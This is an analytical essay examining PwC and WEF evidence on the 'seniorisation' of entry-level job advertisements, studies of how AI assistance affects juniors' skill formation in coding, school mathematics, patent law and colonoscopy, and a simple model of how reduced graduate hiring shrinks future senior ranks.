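Entry-level jobs that survive can still become harder for beginners to get. One way this happens is what PwC calls "seniorisation", in which advertisements for junior posts ask for skills that employers once expected of experienced staff. PwC published its evidence on 15 June, a week before its report with the WEF, in the *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), a study of job advertisements.

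The study uses more than a billion online advertisements from 27 countries and territories, about 41% of them American. Its findings on seniorisation are based on only 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the United States, or roughly 0.2% of the total, according to PwC's press release for the study, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026).

PwC counts an advertisement as entry-level if it asks for no more than two years' experience. If an employer starts asking for three years instead of two, its advertisement drops out of the entry-level data, so a job that has become more senior looks like one that has disappeared.

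### How PwC ranks occupations and classifies skills

PwC ranked occupations by their exposure to AI using an updated version of the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The US government database O*NET lists 52 human abilities, such as oral expression and deductive reasoning, and how much each occupation relies on them. PwC's AI specialists judged how well ten kinds of AI application could perform each ability. PwC then weighted those judgements by how important each ability is to an occupation and what level of it the occupation requires, and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. Lawyers score 0.974, among the highest scores, but they rank below bank tellers in the index in the Stanford payroll study.

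PwC divides the occupations into four equal groups by exposure to AI and looks for skills that have recently appeared in junior advertisements. A skill is *new* to an occupation if junior advertisements mentioned it five times or fewer in 2019 and more than ten times in 2025. It is *traditionally senior* if, within the same group, advertisements for experienced staff mentioned it more than 50 times in 2019 and junior ones mentioned it five times or fewer. In the most exposed group, the skills that are both new and traditionally senior include people management, stakeholder management, mentorship and strategic decision-making.

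In the most exposed quarter, 52% of the new skills were traditionally senior, compared with 7% in the least exposed quarter. The claim that exposed junior jobs are "seven times more likely" to require senior skills comes from this comparison. But PwC compared lists of skills, and each skill counts once however many employers ask for it. If an occupation has 20,000 junior advertisements and 11 of them mention mentorship, mentorship counts as a new skill, although only about one advertisement in 1,800 asks for it. The calculation doesn't show how likely a graduate is to encounter such a requirement.

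The test for senior skills is also flawed, because it counts mentions of a skill instead of the share of advertisements that mention it. Suppose one advertisement in 1,000 mentions resourcefulness at both junior and senior levels. With 60,000 advertisements for experienced staff and 5,000 for juniors, the skill gets 60 senior mentions and five junior ones, so the test labels it traditionally senior even though employers wanted it equally at both levels. PwC acknowledges that there are more advertisements for experienced staff. It considers the effect small because it counts each skill only once, but that doesn't correct a wrong label. If the most exposed quarter has relatively more advertisements for experienced staff, as seems likely for professional work, the 52% is too high.

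### The 35% rise and the 10% fall

In the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, PwC also found that American advertisements for seniorised entry-level jobs rose by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while those for other entry-level jobs fell by 10%. The press release mentions the decline without limiting it to these occupations, as does Lichtenberg's (2026) article in Fortune. Lichtenberg also reports that PwC counted about 11 million early-career advertisements in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018, but many readers will have concluded from his article that ordinary first jobs are becoming scarcer everywhere.

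PwC's report is not entirely clear about what makes a job seniorised. A note under its chart sets a minimum of ten mentions of a skill that is both new and traditionally senior, but the main text describes roles that require more than ten such skills. PwC almost certainly sorted whole occupations, or something close to them, rather than single advertisements. A skill counted as new only if its mentions at least doubled, so otherwise the advertisements containing one would probably have grown by much more than 35%.

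If so, growth in an occupation can produce the label. Suppose two occupations each had 1,000 junior advertisements in 2019, and four in each mentioned stakeholder management. By 2025 the share has doubled in both, from 0.4% to 0.8%. The first occupation still has 1,000 advertisements, so eight mention the skill. The second has grown to 2,000, so 16 do. Employers in both have changed their requirements by the same amount, but the skill counts as new only in the occupation that grew. The method therefore probably accounts for some of the difference between the 35% and the 10%. PwC could check by using shares instead of counts, or by classifying jobs on their 2022 advertisements and measuring growth only after 2022.

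Seniorised jobs, the growing group, are probably still the smaller one. PwC found that the number of junior advertisements in the most exposed quarter had flattened out in the four countries it could track since 2012 (Canada, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which supplies 73% of the data). If the American total stayed level from 2019 to 2025, a 35% rise in seniorised jobs and a 10% fall in the other group would mean that the seniorised share of these advertisements rose from about 22% to 30%.

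PwC suggests using the contrast to tell which junior jobs are likely to decline, and advises people starting their careers to "develop senior skills fast". That advice is reasonable on other grounds, but the advertisements don't show that senior skills protect a job. PwC warns that its chart of junior advertisements by exposure doesn't show that AI caused the differences. But it wrongly presents the Stanford study's 16% figure as a decline in entry-level jobs, the same mistake IBTimes UK made.

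### Whether the jobs have changed or only the advertisements

Dan Priest, PwC's chief AI officer in the United States, told Lichtenberg that job postings show only how employers' demand is changing. An employer may ask for leadership, find that no applicant with two years' experience has any, and hire a 22-year-old without it, which would make seniorisation mostly a matter of wording. It may instead hire a 30-year-old, which would shut beginners out.

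The wording of a job advertisement can change even when the work doesn't. Recruiters can easily add "stakeholder management" to an advertisement, and they copy from one another. Many now use generative AI to write the text, which makes it even easier to produce a long list of impressive qualities. A junior job that really requires senior skills ought to pay more, so pay is a useful check. The Stanford economists found little difference in base salaries by age or exposure to AI, which is some evidence that employers have raised the requirements in their advertisements more than in the jobs themselves.

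The Harvard study's evidence on the tasks listed in junior job advertisements suggests that the content of junior work is changing, at least at firms that have adopted AI.

Growth in online advertising is mainly a problem for comparisons between the most and least exposed quarters. By 2025 there were 4.7 advertisements for every one in 2012 in the least exposed quarter and 1.9 in the most exposed, according to Lichtenberg. Some of this gap may be because builders and kitchens that once advertised in a window or a local paper now do so online, while office employers had mostly moved online already. The 35% and the 10% should be less affected, since both come from highly exposed occupations in one country.

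PwC calls a job "professionalised" if AI takes the easier tasks and leaves the expert ones, and "democratised" if AI takes the expert tasks. Recruiters' jobs are professionalised because AI can screen CVs, which leaves recruiters to negotiate contracts. But screening CVs is the sort of task firms give to new recruiters, so professionalised jobs may become harder to enter even as they become more valuable. Only 22% of advertised jobs are professionalised, however. The 52% that are democratised include software developers and accounting clerks, and these jobs should become easier for beginners to do. PwC also divides entry-level jobs into two tracks, but it uses a different rule, so the seniorised jobs are not simply the junior end of the professionalised ones.

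### Net skill change

PwC measures how fast requirements are changing with a statistic that the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray developed in 2020. For each skill, it takes the share of an occupation's advertisements that mention the skill in two different years and finds the difference. It then ignores the plus or minus signs and adds the differences up:

net skill change = Σ | share in 2025 − share in 2019 |

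In PwC's example, 100 advertisements mention one skill 50 times in the first year and 65 times in the second, a change of 0.15. Mentions of another skill fall from 30 to 25, a change of 0.05. The net skill change is the sum of the two, 0.20. "Net" is an odd name for this, because a fall in one skill is added to a rise in another instead of offsetting it.

Between 2019 and 2023, net skill change was 25% greater in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed quarter. The difference since 2019 had grown to 66% by 2024 and 116% by 2025. These figures fit the timing of generative AI's spread better than the seniorisation figures do, because those compare only two years.

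The statistic doesn't show whether jobs are getting harder, because an occupation that drops ten demanding skills scores as highly as one that adds them. The score also depends on how many skills an advertisement lists. If a cleaning job has four listed skills and each goes from appearing in 50% of advertisements to 55%, its net skill change is 0.20. An analyst's job with 20 listed skills that rise by the same amount scores 1.00. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, which tend to have longer lists, so some of the 2.2 may reflect length. List length can't easily explain why the gap has grown, unless the lists for office jobs have been growing faster than those for other jobs.

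The PwC chart covers jobs at every level worldwide, but Humphries, Brown and Plasschaert gave the same figure, 2.2, for entry-level occupations when they presented the WEF report. A separate calculation for entry-level jobs may have produced the same result. If there was no such calculation, the figure describes jobs in general and is little evidence of whether entry-level jobs are changing faster than other jobs.

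PwC also reports that new tasks in the most exposed occupations rely more on "human-intensive" abilities such as empathy, judgement and creativity. On a scale from 0 to 1, tasks added to O*NET between 2022 and 2025 averaged 0.47 in the most exposed quarter and 0.19 in the least exposed. But exposed jobs already relied on these abilities about as much, with all tasks in 2025 averaging 0.48 in democratised jobs and 0.45 in professionalised ones. PwC's figures are clearer evidence of a lasting difference between office and manual work than of a shift towards human skills.

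### Growing companies and the juniors in them

PwC's most reassuring result is that companies in industries exposed to AI have been adding staff. From 2018 to 2025, headcount grew by 52.2% at the most exposed quarter of companies and by 35.7% at the least exposed. PwC calls the first figure "double" the second, but it is about 1.5 times as large. Growth since 2022 was about double, at roughly 20% and 10% based on the yearly figures.

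The figures come from Orbis, a database of company accounts. PwC started with 144,524 companies with a turnover of at least $50 million, and kept the 52,274 that had usable data for the start and end of the period. Companies that went out of business are missing, as PwC acknowledges, so both growth rates are higher than they would be for all employers. PwC also added up the staff of all the companies in each quarter before calculating growth, which gives the largest employers the most influence.

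Exposure here depends on a company's industry, not on whether it uses AI, so an insurer that has never bought an AI tool still counts as highly exposed. Exposed industries could have grown faster because people wanted more insurance or software. Companies in those industries were already slightly ahead in 2022, at 26.7% against 23.3%, though most of the gap appeared later.

PwC argues that "superstar" companies, the top fifth of the most exposed group by growth in revenue per employee, are especially inclined to use AI for expansion. But their headcount grew by 44%, less than the 52.2% for the group as a whole.

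None of these figures shows how many of the new employees were juniors, because the accounts give a company's total staff, not their ages or grades. A company with 1,000 employees, 300 of them juniors, could grow by 52.2% while cutting its juniors by 10%, which would leave it with 270 juniors and 1,252 others. The Harvard study found a similar pattern at firms that adopted AI. PwC's own survey of chief executives is consistent with this, since 49% expected AI to reduce junior hiring and only 12% expected it to reduce senior hiring.

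Lichtenberg infers from seniorisation that juniors make up a shrinking share of new staff. That may well be true, but PwC has not matched the advertisements to the company accounts, which come from different sources. A count of new employees by age at the same 52,274 companies would answer the question.

### What entry-level workers report

People in these jobs are less worried about AI than readers of the July headlines might expect. In PwC's 2025 survey, which allowed more than one answer, 47% of entry-level workers were curious about AI's effect on their work, 38% were excited and 29% were worried. The figures for workers at all levels were 50%, 41% and 26%, according to FM magazine's *Workers generally at ease with tech; about half don’t trust senior leaders*, so entry-level workers were only slightly more negative than workers overall. Not all the entry-level workers were young, and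 PwC found much lower use of AI among the older ones.

It is surprising that 45% in the WEF report spend more time working because of AI, since the technology is supposed to take over junior work. Some may be checking the AI's output or learning to use it, and others may have received more work because their managers expect them to be faster. It would help to know how much extra time they meant. HR Dive reports that only 14% of all the workers surveyed in 2025 used generative AI daily. Unless beginners use it far more than their colleagues, many of the 45% are occasional users, and the extra time may be small.

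The 28% who expect at least half of their skills to lose relevance within three years may be wrong, since beginners' forecasts are not strong evidence about the future of an occupation. But these forecasts can affect what beginners do next, because someone who thinks a skill will soon be useless has little reason to spend two years getting good at it.

### Access to training

If employers want junior staff to have senior skills, someone has to teach them those skills. Priest told Lichtenberg that "the answer can't simply be to raise the bar and hope talent appears".

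PwC's next survey, published in September 2026, suggests that training is not keeping up with AI use. It covered 49,364 workers of all levels in 48 countries and regions. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026), 64% used AI at work, up ten percentage points from a year earlier, while the share with access to the learning and development they needed fell from 59% to 51%.

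PwC sorted the workers by how scarce their skills were and how advanced they were with AI. *'Engine room' workers being left behind, says PwC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 14% were "front-runners", with both scarce skills and strong AI abilities. Another 18% were good with AI but had less scarce skills, and 11% had scarce skills but were less advanced with AI. The remaining majority, whom PwC calls the "engine room", had neither advantage, and fewer than 40% of them had the training they needed. Canadian HR Reporter reports that only half of this group felt confident about their job security, compared with 85% of front-runners.

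These groups don't correspond to career stages, and a graduate who is good with AI could belong to either of the first two. The 2025 survey gives a better idea of where juniors stand. It found that 51% of non-managers had the training they needed, compared with 66% of managers and 72% of senior executives (PwC, 2025). If non-managers' access then fell as much as overall access did, by eight points, it is now about 43%.

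In 2025, 75% of daily AI users had the training resources they needed, compared with 59% of infrequent users, HR Dive reports. If access within each group had stayed the same, greater use of AI should, if anything, have raised the overall share of people with enough training.

However, the drop doesn't prove that employers cut their training. For the American results of the previous survey, PwC's *Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey* (2026) counted people who "moderately or strongly agree" that they have access to the resources they need. Their answers depend on how much training they think they need as well as how much they get. Workers whose jobs have changed a lot in a year will want more, so an employer could offer the same courses in 2026 as in 2025 and still have more dissatisfied staff.

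## How juniors learn when AI does the routine work

Employers have long relied on the work itself, as well as training courses, to teach people a profession. The warning about a future shortage of leaders assumes that dull tasks train the people who do them, and that a junior who hands those tasks to AI will therefore end the year with less skill than one who did them by hand.

A junior auditor might check a builders' merchant's invoices against its orders and delivery notes. After a few hundred invoices, she knows who the suppliers are, what timber costs and which manager approves what. She also gets better at spotting errors, such as an invoice entered twice or a December bill for bricks that arrived in January. Judgement takes longer to learn. A £400 discrepancy may be a typing mistake or a sign that a manager is approving his own purchases, and she has to decide whether to bother her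 supervisor about it.

Suppose a firm buys software that matches every invoice and shows a junior employee only the three that don't fit. She may learn faster because she spends the day on odd cases instead of waiting for one to turn up. But she no longer sees the ordinary invoices that would teach her what a normal one looks like, and she never sees any fraud the software misses.

Murray (2026), in *When AI takes the first step*, calls much of this "grunt work" but argues that it gave graduates instincts that classrooms seldom teach. Many senior people would agree, though having done such work themselves gives them a motive to believe it was worthwhile. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that the mechanism is "productive struggle", in which people come to understand something by having to work at it. Experimenters can test this by giving some people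 AI, then taking it away and seeing what they can do.

### Output, unaided skill and checking

AI can affect a junior's output, her skill without AI and her skill at checking AI, sometimes in different directions. For a junior auditor, output is the quality of the file she produces with the software. A supervisor could test her unaided skill by giving her a box of invoices and no software. To test her checking, the supervisor could plant a fraud that the software misses and see whether she finds it.

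Employers see workers' output every day but only occasionally see what they can do without AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) describes "skill compression", the narrowing of the gap between beginners and veterans when both have the same AI tools. This finding concerns output, so two people whose work looks equally good may still differ widely in what they can do without the tools.

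A future senior mainly needs to be good at checking. An audit partner signs accounts that AI helped to prepare, and she will seldom have to work without software. Unaided skill matters largely because checking depends on it. An auditor who doesn't know what belongs in the accounts will find it hard to notice a missing entry. But skill isn't enough, because a capable auditor may still trust the software too much and miss an error she would have caught in a colleague's work.

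Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that losing a routine skill would do little harm if AI were always available and always right. How much the following experiments matter therefore depends on how often AI will fail at work that seniors are responsible for.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a junior's first weeks with an unfamiliar tool. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short coding tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

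The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The widely quoted "17% lower" is a gap in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The 17-point figure may be slightly too high, because the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

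The widest gap was on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This gap is the most worrying part of the result, because programmers need debugging skills to check code written by AI. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare results by question type, so the comparison needs repeating.

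Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. They were beginners only at Trio, the library used in the experiment. Someone with seven years' experience who learns little about one library can still program, but a graduate in a first job may lack that foundation, so the experiment could understate the harm to real beginners.

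Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had AI write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
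| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the programmers without AI and took roughly three minutes less. That is encouraging, but the groups are tiny (the 86% is the average of two people) and participants chose their own approach. Curious programmers may both ask more questions and remember more of the answers, so the table doesn't show that telling the others to ask about concepts would have helped them learn more.

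### Answers and hints in school mathematics

A school experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers decided who got which kind of help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In four 90-minute sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third with a tutoring version that gave hints without revealing the answer (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

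During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those with textbooks, and those with the tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On a test afterwards, without AI, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group in relative terms (for example, about 50 out of 100 rather than 60). The tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

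Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils with the plain chatbot used it as a "crutch". The second chatbot's hints prevented most of the harm but produced no extra learning, even though practice scores more than doubled. An employer who judged training by the quality of the practice work would have considered both chatbots a success.

A trainee accountant has more reason to learn the work than a 15-year-old has to learn trigonometry, so I expect a plain chatbot to harm learning less in an office than in a classroom. However, deadlines would tend to increase the harm.

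### Support agents and lawyers at work

The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in which AI helped novices most, is better news for beginners. Higher output with AI does not by itself show that agents learned anything. But Yao reports that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so at least some of the improvement seems to have stayed with them.

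Customer support is unusually suited to learning from AI. According to *Generative AI at work*, an economist's reading notes on the paper, the tasks are text-based and stable, and the AI learned from the records of highly productive agents. A novice therefore spends the day reading good answers to questions that will come up again, and can pick up the phrasing without instruction. An auditor gets no such examples from software that only identifies matching invoices. Handling chats faster is also a narrower skill than recognizing when a customer has misdescribed the problem.

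The best new evidence from professional work is a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave a randomly chosen group an AI drafting tool. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, the sample was 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, of whom 91 completed the programme. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI.

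Drafts by lawyers with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after ten days and 0.38 better after 90. An improvement of 0.38 would lift an average draft to about the 65th percentile. The study's juniors, defined as lawyers with less than seven years' experience, improved most.

After 90 days the lawyers also reviewed a patent draft without AI. Those who had been using the tool did 0.32 standard deviations better overall, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). This counts against the idea that AI erodes professional skill in general. But the advantage was 0.45 standard deviations among senior lawyers, while juniors showed no average gain. Juniors who had used AI were more likely than other juniors to do either well or badly. Autor and colleagues suggest that the tool sped up learning for some of them and replaced it for others.

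*The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Autor warned young professionals of an "illusion of competence". The juniors' drafts had improved more than anyone else's, so the danger is real. But the evidence about juniors is thin, because only 24 took the unaided test, 17 in the AI group and seven in the group without AI, according to the Korean forum summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between their averages is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. The test would probably have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss.

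Google paid for the experiment, supplied the tool and employs six of the seven economists, including Zanna Iscenko, who argued that interest rates caused the hiring slowdown. A company that sells AI would presumably have preferred a clear gain for juniors, so Google's involvement gives little reason to doubt the disappointing part of the result.

Law students did better in another trial, which co-author Daniel Schwarcz discussed in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* from the American Arbitration Association. Students who used AI early on to pull legal material together later applied it better than the others, even when nobody had AI. But when all of them used AI to revise their memos, weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) notes that the tasks were more structured than much of lawyers' real work. The trial still shows that the same people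 can gain from AI at one stage of a job and lose from it at another.

### Doctors before, during and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals already count how often each doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer, so researchers can measure skill by a result that matters to patients rather than by a quiz score.

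Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a margin of error of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this drop.

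The 1,443 examinations were not part of a randomised trial, so the season or a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. Once AI was available, doctors may also have kept it for harder cases or those where they were more likely to find something, which would lower the detection rate in the rest. The doctors were experienced, so the study concerns the loss of an existing skill, whereas trainees need to acquire one.

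*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed seven less experienced and six experienced doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The less experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the rates before and after AI were practically the same. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed throughout.

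Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last, but it didn't. They conclude that AI left the doctors' own skill neither better nor worse. For trainees, no change may still mean missed learning, because they might have improved without AI in the 17 months that passed, on average, between the first stage and the last. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether they would have. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 examinations or fewer in the final stage, too few to measure their skill well.

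The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients, and a habit of waiting for the marker on the screen might fade once the marker is permanently removed. But few hospitals or audit firms buy AI planning to remove it, so a senior who uses it most days and occasionally has to work without it is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

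In a small Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had learned with AI later performed better when working independently than those who had trained conventionally. This result is more hopeful, but the study included only six doctors, so one or two gifted trainees could account for the difference.

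### Catching AI's mistakes

Few of these studies directly test whether people notice when AI is wrong. The patent lawyers' unaided review comes close, because they had to find the faults in a draft, and so do the debugging questions in the Trio quiz. But in both cases the participants knew they were looking for problems, whereas at work the AI's answer usually looks finished.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people withheld judgement 35% of the time when they had no AI and 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. The experimenters had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but they still withheld judgement far less often than people without AI. They could evidently think for themselves when they had a reason to, but the AI had made them less willing to.

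Nobody knows whether the effect would be as large with an AI that is usually right. *The Capability Transfer* argues that such an AI creates a different problem. If the software is right 99 times in 100, the auditor can sensibly accept every answer, but then she misses the practice that would help her recognise the wrong one. More reliable software improves her work but makes her training worse.

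Experience alone doesn't protect people from an AI's mistakes. Jussupow and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Yao, found that both novice doctors and experienced radiologists misdiagnosed more cases when the AI misled them than when they worked without it. Practice with the AI's errors may help more. Murray reports that Caitlin Bentley of King's College London gave ship operators practice in dealing with an AI system's mistakes, and that they did much better when the same problems came up later. Those who performed worse were just as confident, so a firm will learn little by asking its juniors whether AI is harming their skills.

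### Which uses preserved learning, and for how long

Across these studies, people kept learning when they still had to think about the problem themselves. Pupils who got hints did as well on the test as those with textbooks, and programmers who asked about concepts remembered about as much as those without AI. People who had AI write the code or give the answer generally learned less. The evidence is strongest for hints because Bastani and colleagues assigned the hints at random.

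The timing of help may matter as well as the kind. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of medical novices at a Chinese hospital, cites evidence that AI help does more harm when people get it before they have tried to understand the task. For the auditor, this would mean checking a batch of invoices herself and then comparing her list of problems with the software's. She would get an immediate correction for each error she missed, which few supervisors have time to give, but the firm would pay to have the same batch checked twice.

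Chess players have long trained with computers, which raised their ratings by roughly 11 points a year, according to research by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) that Yao cites. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to find their own moves, and tournaments banned computers. By contrast, an AI that writes the code or matches the invoices does the junior's own work.

The learning lost in a 35-minute task doesn't show how much people would lose over a career. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150, so the programmers had little reason to learn Trio, and anyone who needed it the following week could have read the manual. Over a longer period, however, small losses may compound, because people learn the harder parts of a job by building on the easier ones. The tools have also changed, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss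 with AI agents than with their chat assistant, because people using agents don't have to stop and work out what to ask.

Yao's study covers the longest period, following 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who scored one standard deviation higher on this pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. The link was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Among those who took up programming in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a shift towards the pattern was associated with slightly better scores there.

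Yao suggests that the contests select people who use AI to help them practise, not to solve the problems for them. That is plausible, but talented programmers also solve problems at the first attempt without AI. The pattern also didn't begin exactly when the new tools were released. A 6% loss would be far smaller than the short experiments might lead people to fear, but the figure comes from a site where people practise for fun or competition and nobody is waiting for the code.

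*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. AI companies have records of how millions of people use their products, but these show the work people do with AI, not what they could do alone. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only for small groups and short periods. The results so far are good evidence that juniors learn less from a task when AI does it for them, but much weaker evidence that today's juniors will become worse seniors, because senior roles may require different skills by then and juniors may have learned them some other way.

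The senior patent lawyers, who retained the most from working with AI, had also learned much of their trade before it existed. Nobody can yet run the same test on seniors who had AI from their first day at work. The study counts lawyers as senior once they have seven years' experience, so those who started when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 will not qualify until late 2029.

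## How fewer juniors today become fewer leaders and specialists later

The warning from the WEF and PwC is also hard to test because it takes about seven years to get from a first job to a senior one. A firm that cuts its graduate intake in 2026 saves money straight away but won't notice a shortage of senior staff until about 2033. By then it is too late to hire the graduates it needed in 2026, and the executive who made the cut may well have retired.

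### The pipeline as arithmetic

The number of new seniors in any year depends on how many juniors the firm hired some years earlier and how many of them stayed:

new seniors = H × r^L

Each year, about H × r^L of a firm's recruits become seniors, where L is the number of years it takes to become senior, H is the number of juniors the firm hired L years ago, and r is the share of staff who stay from one year to the next. Suppose a firm hires 100 juniors a year, keeps 80% of them each year and needs seven years to turn one into a senior. Since 0.8^7 is about 0.21, about 21 of each year's recruits become seniors. If 10% of the seniors leave or retire each year, their number will level off at about 210, when 21 leave and 21 join them each year.

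Now suppose the firm cuts its intake by 16%, to 84, from 2026 onwards. (The 16% borrows only the size of the best-known Stanford figure, which doesn't measure hiring.)

| Year | New seniors that year | Total seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2032 | 21.0 | 210 |
| 2033 | 17.6 | 206 |
| 2037 | 17.6 | 196 |
| 2042 | 17.6 | 188 |
| Eventually | 17.6 | 176 |

The cut doesn't affect the number of seniors for the first seven years. By 2037, when five smaller classes have reached senior level, the firm has about 14 fewer seniors than it would have had, a loss of under 7%. The loss takes decades to reach the full 16%, because most of the seniors in 2037 joined before the cut.

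The values of r and L determine when the loss arrives and how many people it involves, but not the final percentage. If nothing else changes at a firm, a 16% smaller intake eventually means 16% fewer seniors. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, projects that a junior of 2025 will reach senior-level design work between 2030 and 2035.

A short slump does much less damage than a permanent cut. If the firm goes back to hiring 100 juniors after three years, the shortfall peaks at about nine seniors in 2035 and then shrinks by a tenth each year.

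Estimates based on headcount alone also assume that a recruit in 2026 learns as much at work as a recruit in 2016 did, which is uncertain. *The Capability Transfer* instead models the number of new seniors as depending on how much unaided practice juniors get at the tasks AI can't be trusted with. That practice falls when juniors hand work to AI, and also when AI becomes reliable at more tasks, because fewer are left to practise on. A firm could therefore keep hiring 100 juniors and still run short of seniors. If it hired 84 and each got three-quarters of the old amount of practice, a model of this kind would predict about 13 new seniors a year instead of 21.

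### What one firm can do and an occupation can't

A single firm could offset the smaller intake by keeping slightly more of its staff. If yearly retention rose from 80% to 82%, 84 recruits would yield 20.9 seniors, almost the same number as before. The firm would need to retain only one in ten of the people who now leave each year. It could instead hire three or four seniors a year from its competitors.

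Neither remedy works if every firm in the occupation needs it, because firms recruit from one another. Suppose that of every 20 people who leave the firm, 15 join a competitor and five leave the occupation. If the firm persuades one of the 15 to stay, it gains a future senior and a competitor loses one. Across the occupation, yearly retention is already 95%, and about 70 of every 100 recruits become senior somewhere. With only 84 recruits, about 59 do. To get back to 70, the occupation would have to raise retention to 97.4%, which means nearly halving the share of people who leave it each year.

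An occupation can partly adjust. Firms competing for scarce auditors would drive up pay, which might bring back people who had left or persuade others to retire later. In the example, seniors stay senior for ten years on average. If they stayed for 12, the smaller intake would support as many seniors as before. Firms could also recruit abroad, though that moves the shortage to another country.

### Why firms cut even when they see the risk

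An employer who understands this may still hire fewer juniors, because the firm that pays for training often doesn't get the benefit. The economist Gary Becker set out the problem in 1964. A firm is willing to teach skills that are useful only to itself, such as using its own stock system, but rivals can poach workers it has taught general skills. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* asks why Goldman Sachs would spend millions training analysts whom JPMorgan could later hire.

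Becker argued that workers pay for general training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. Luis Rayo of the Kellogg School of Management describes the bargain in Kellogg Insight (2026) as a master telling an apprentice, "I'm going to pay you less than how much you produce." Law firms do something similar. According to Silicon Continent, a firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts. These fees pay for the lawyer's education, and the arrangement fails if software reviews the contracts in minutes.

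In the 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tried to explain why many German employers pay for apprenticeships in skills that other firms could use. They argued that a trained worker's pay usually rises by less than her output, partly because rivals can't easily tell how good she is. Her employer keeps the difference and can use it to recover the cost of training her. If she leaves, her next employer keeps the difference instead. Economists call that gain a training externality, and the firm that trained her has no reason to consider it when deciding how many people to train.

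Suppose a junior costs a firm $10,000 a year more than she produces for three years, or $30,000 in all. If she stays after that, she will produce $100,000 more than she is paid over the rest of her career, but there is only a 50% chance that she will stay. The firm can expect $50,000 back for the $30,000 it spends, so it hires her.

Then AI becomes able to do much of her work, which reduces the value of that work by $20,000 a year. Training her now costs $30,000 a year, or $90,000 in all, and the firm can still expect only $50,000 back. It expects to lose $40,000, so it doesn't hire her. But if she would be equally productive at another firm, society would have gained $100,000 for $90,000, so the firm's sensible decision leaves society as a whole $10,000 worse off.

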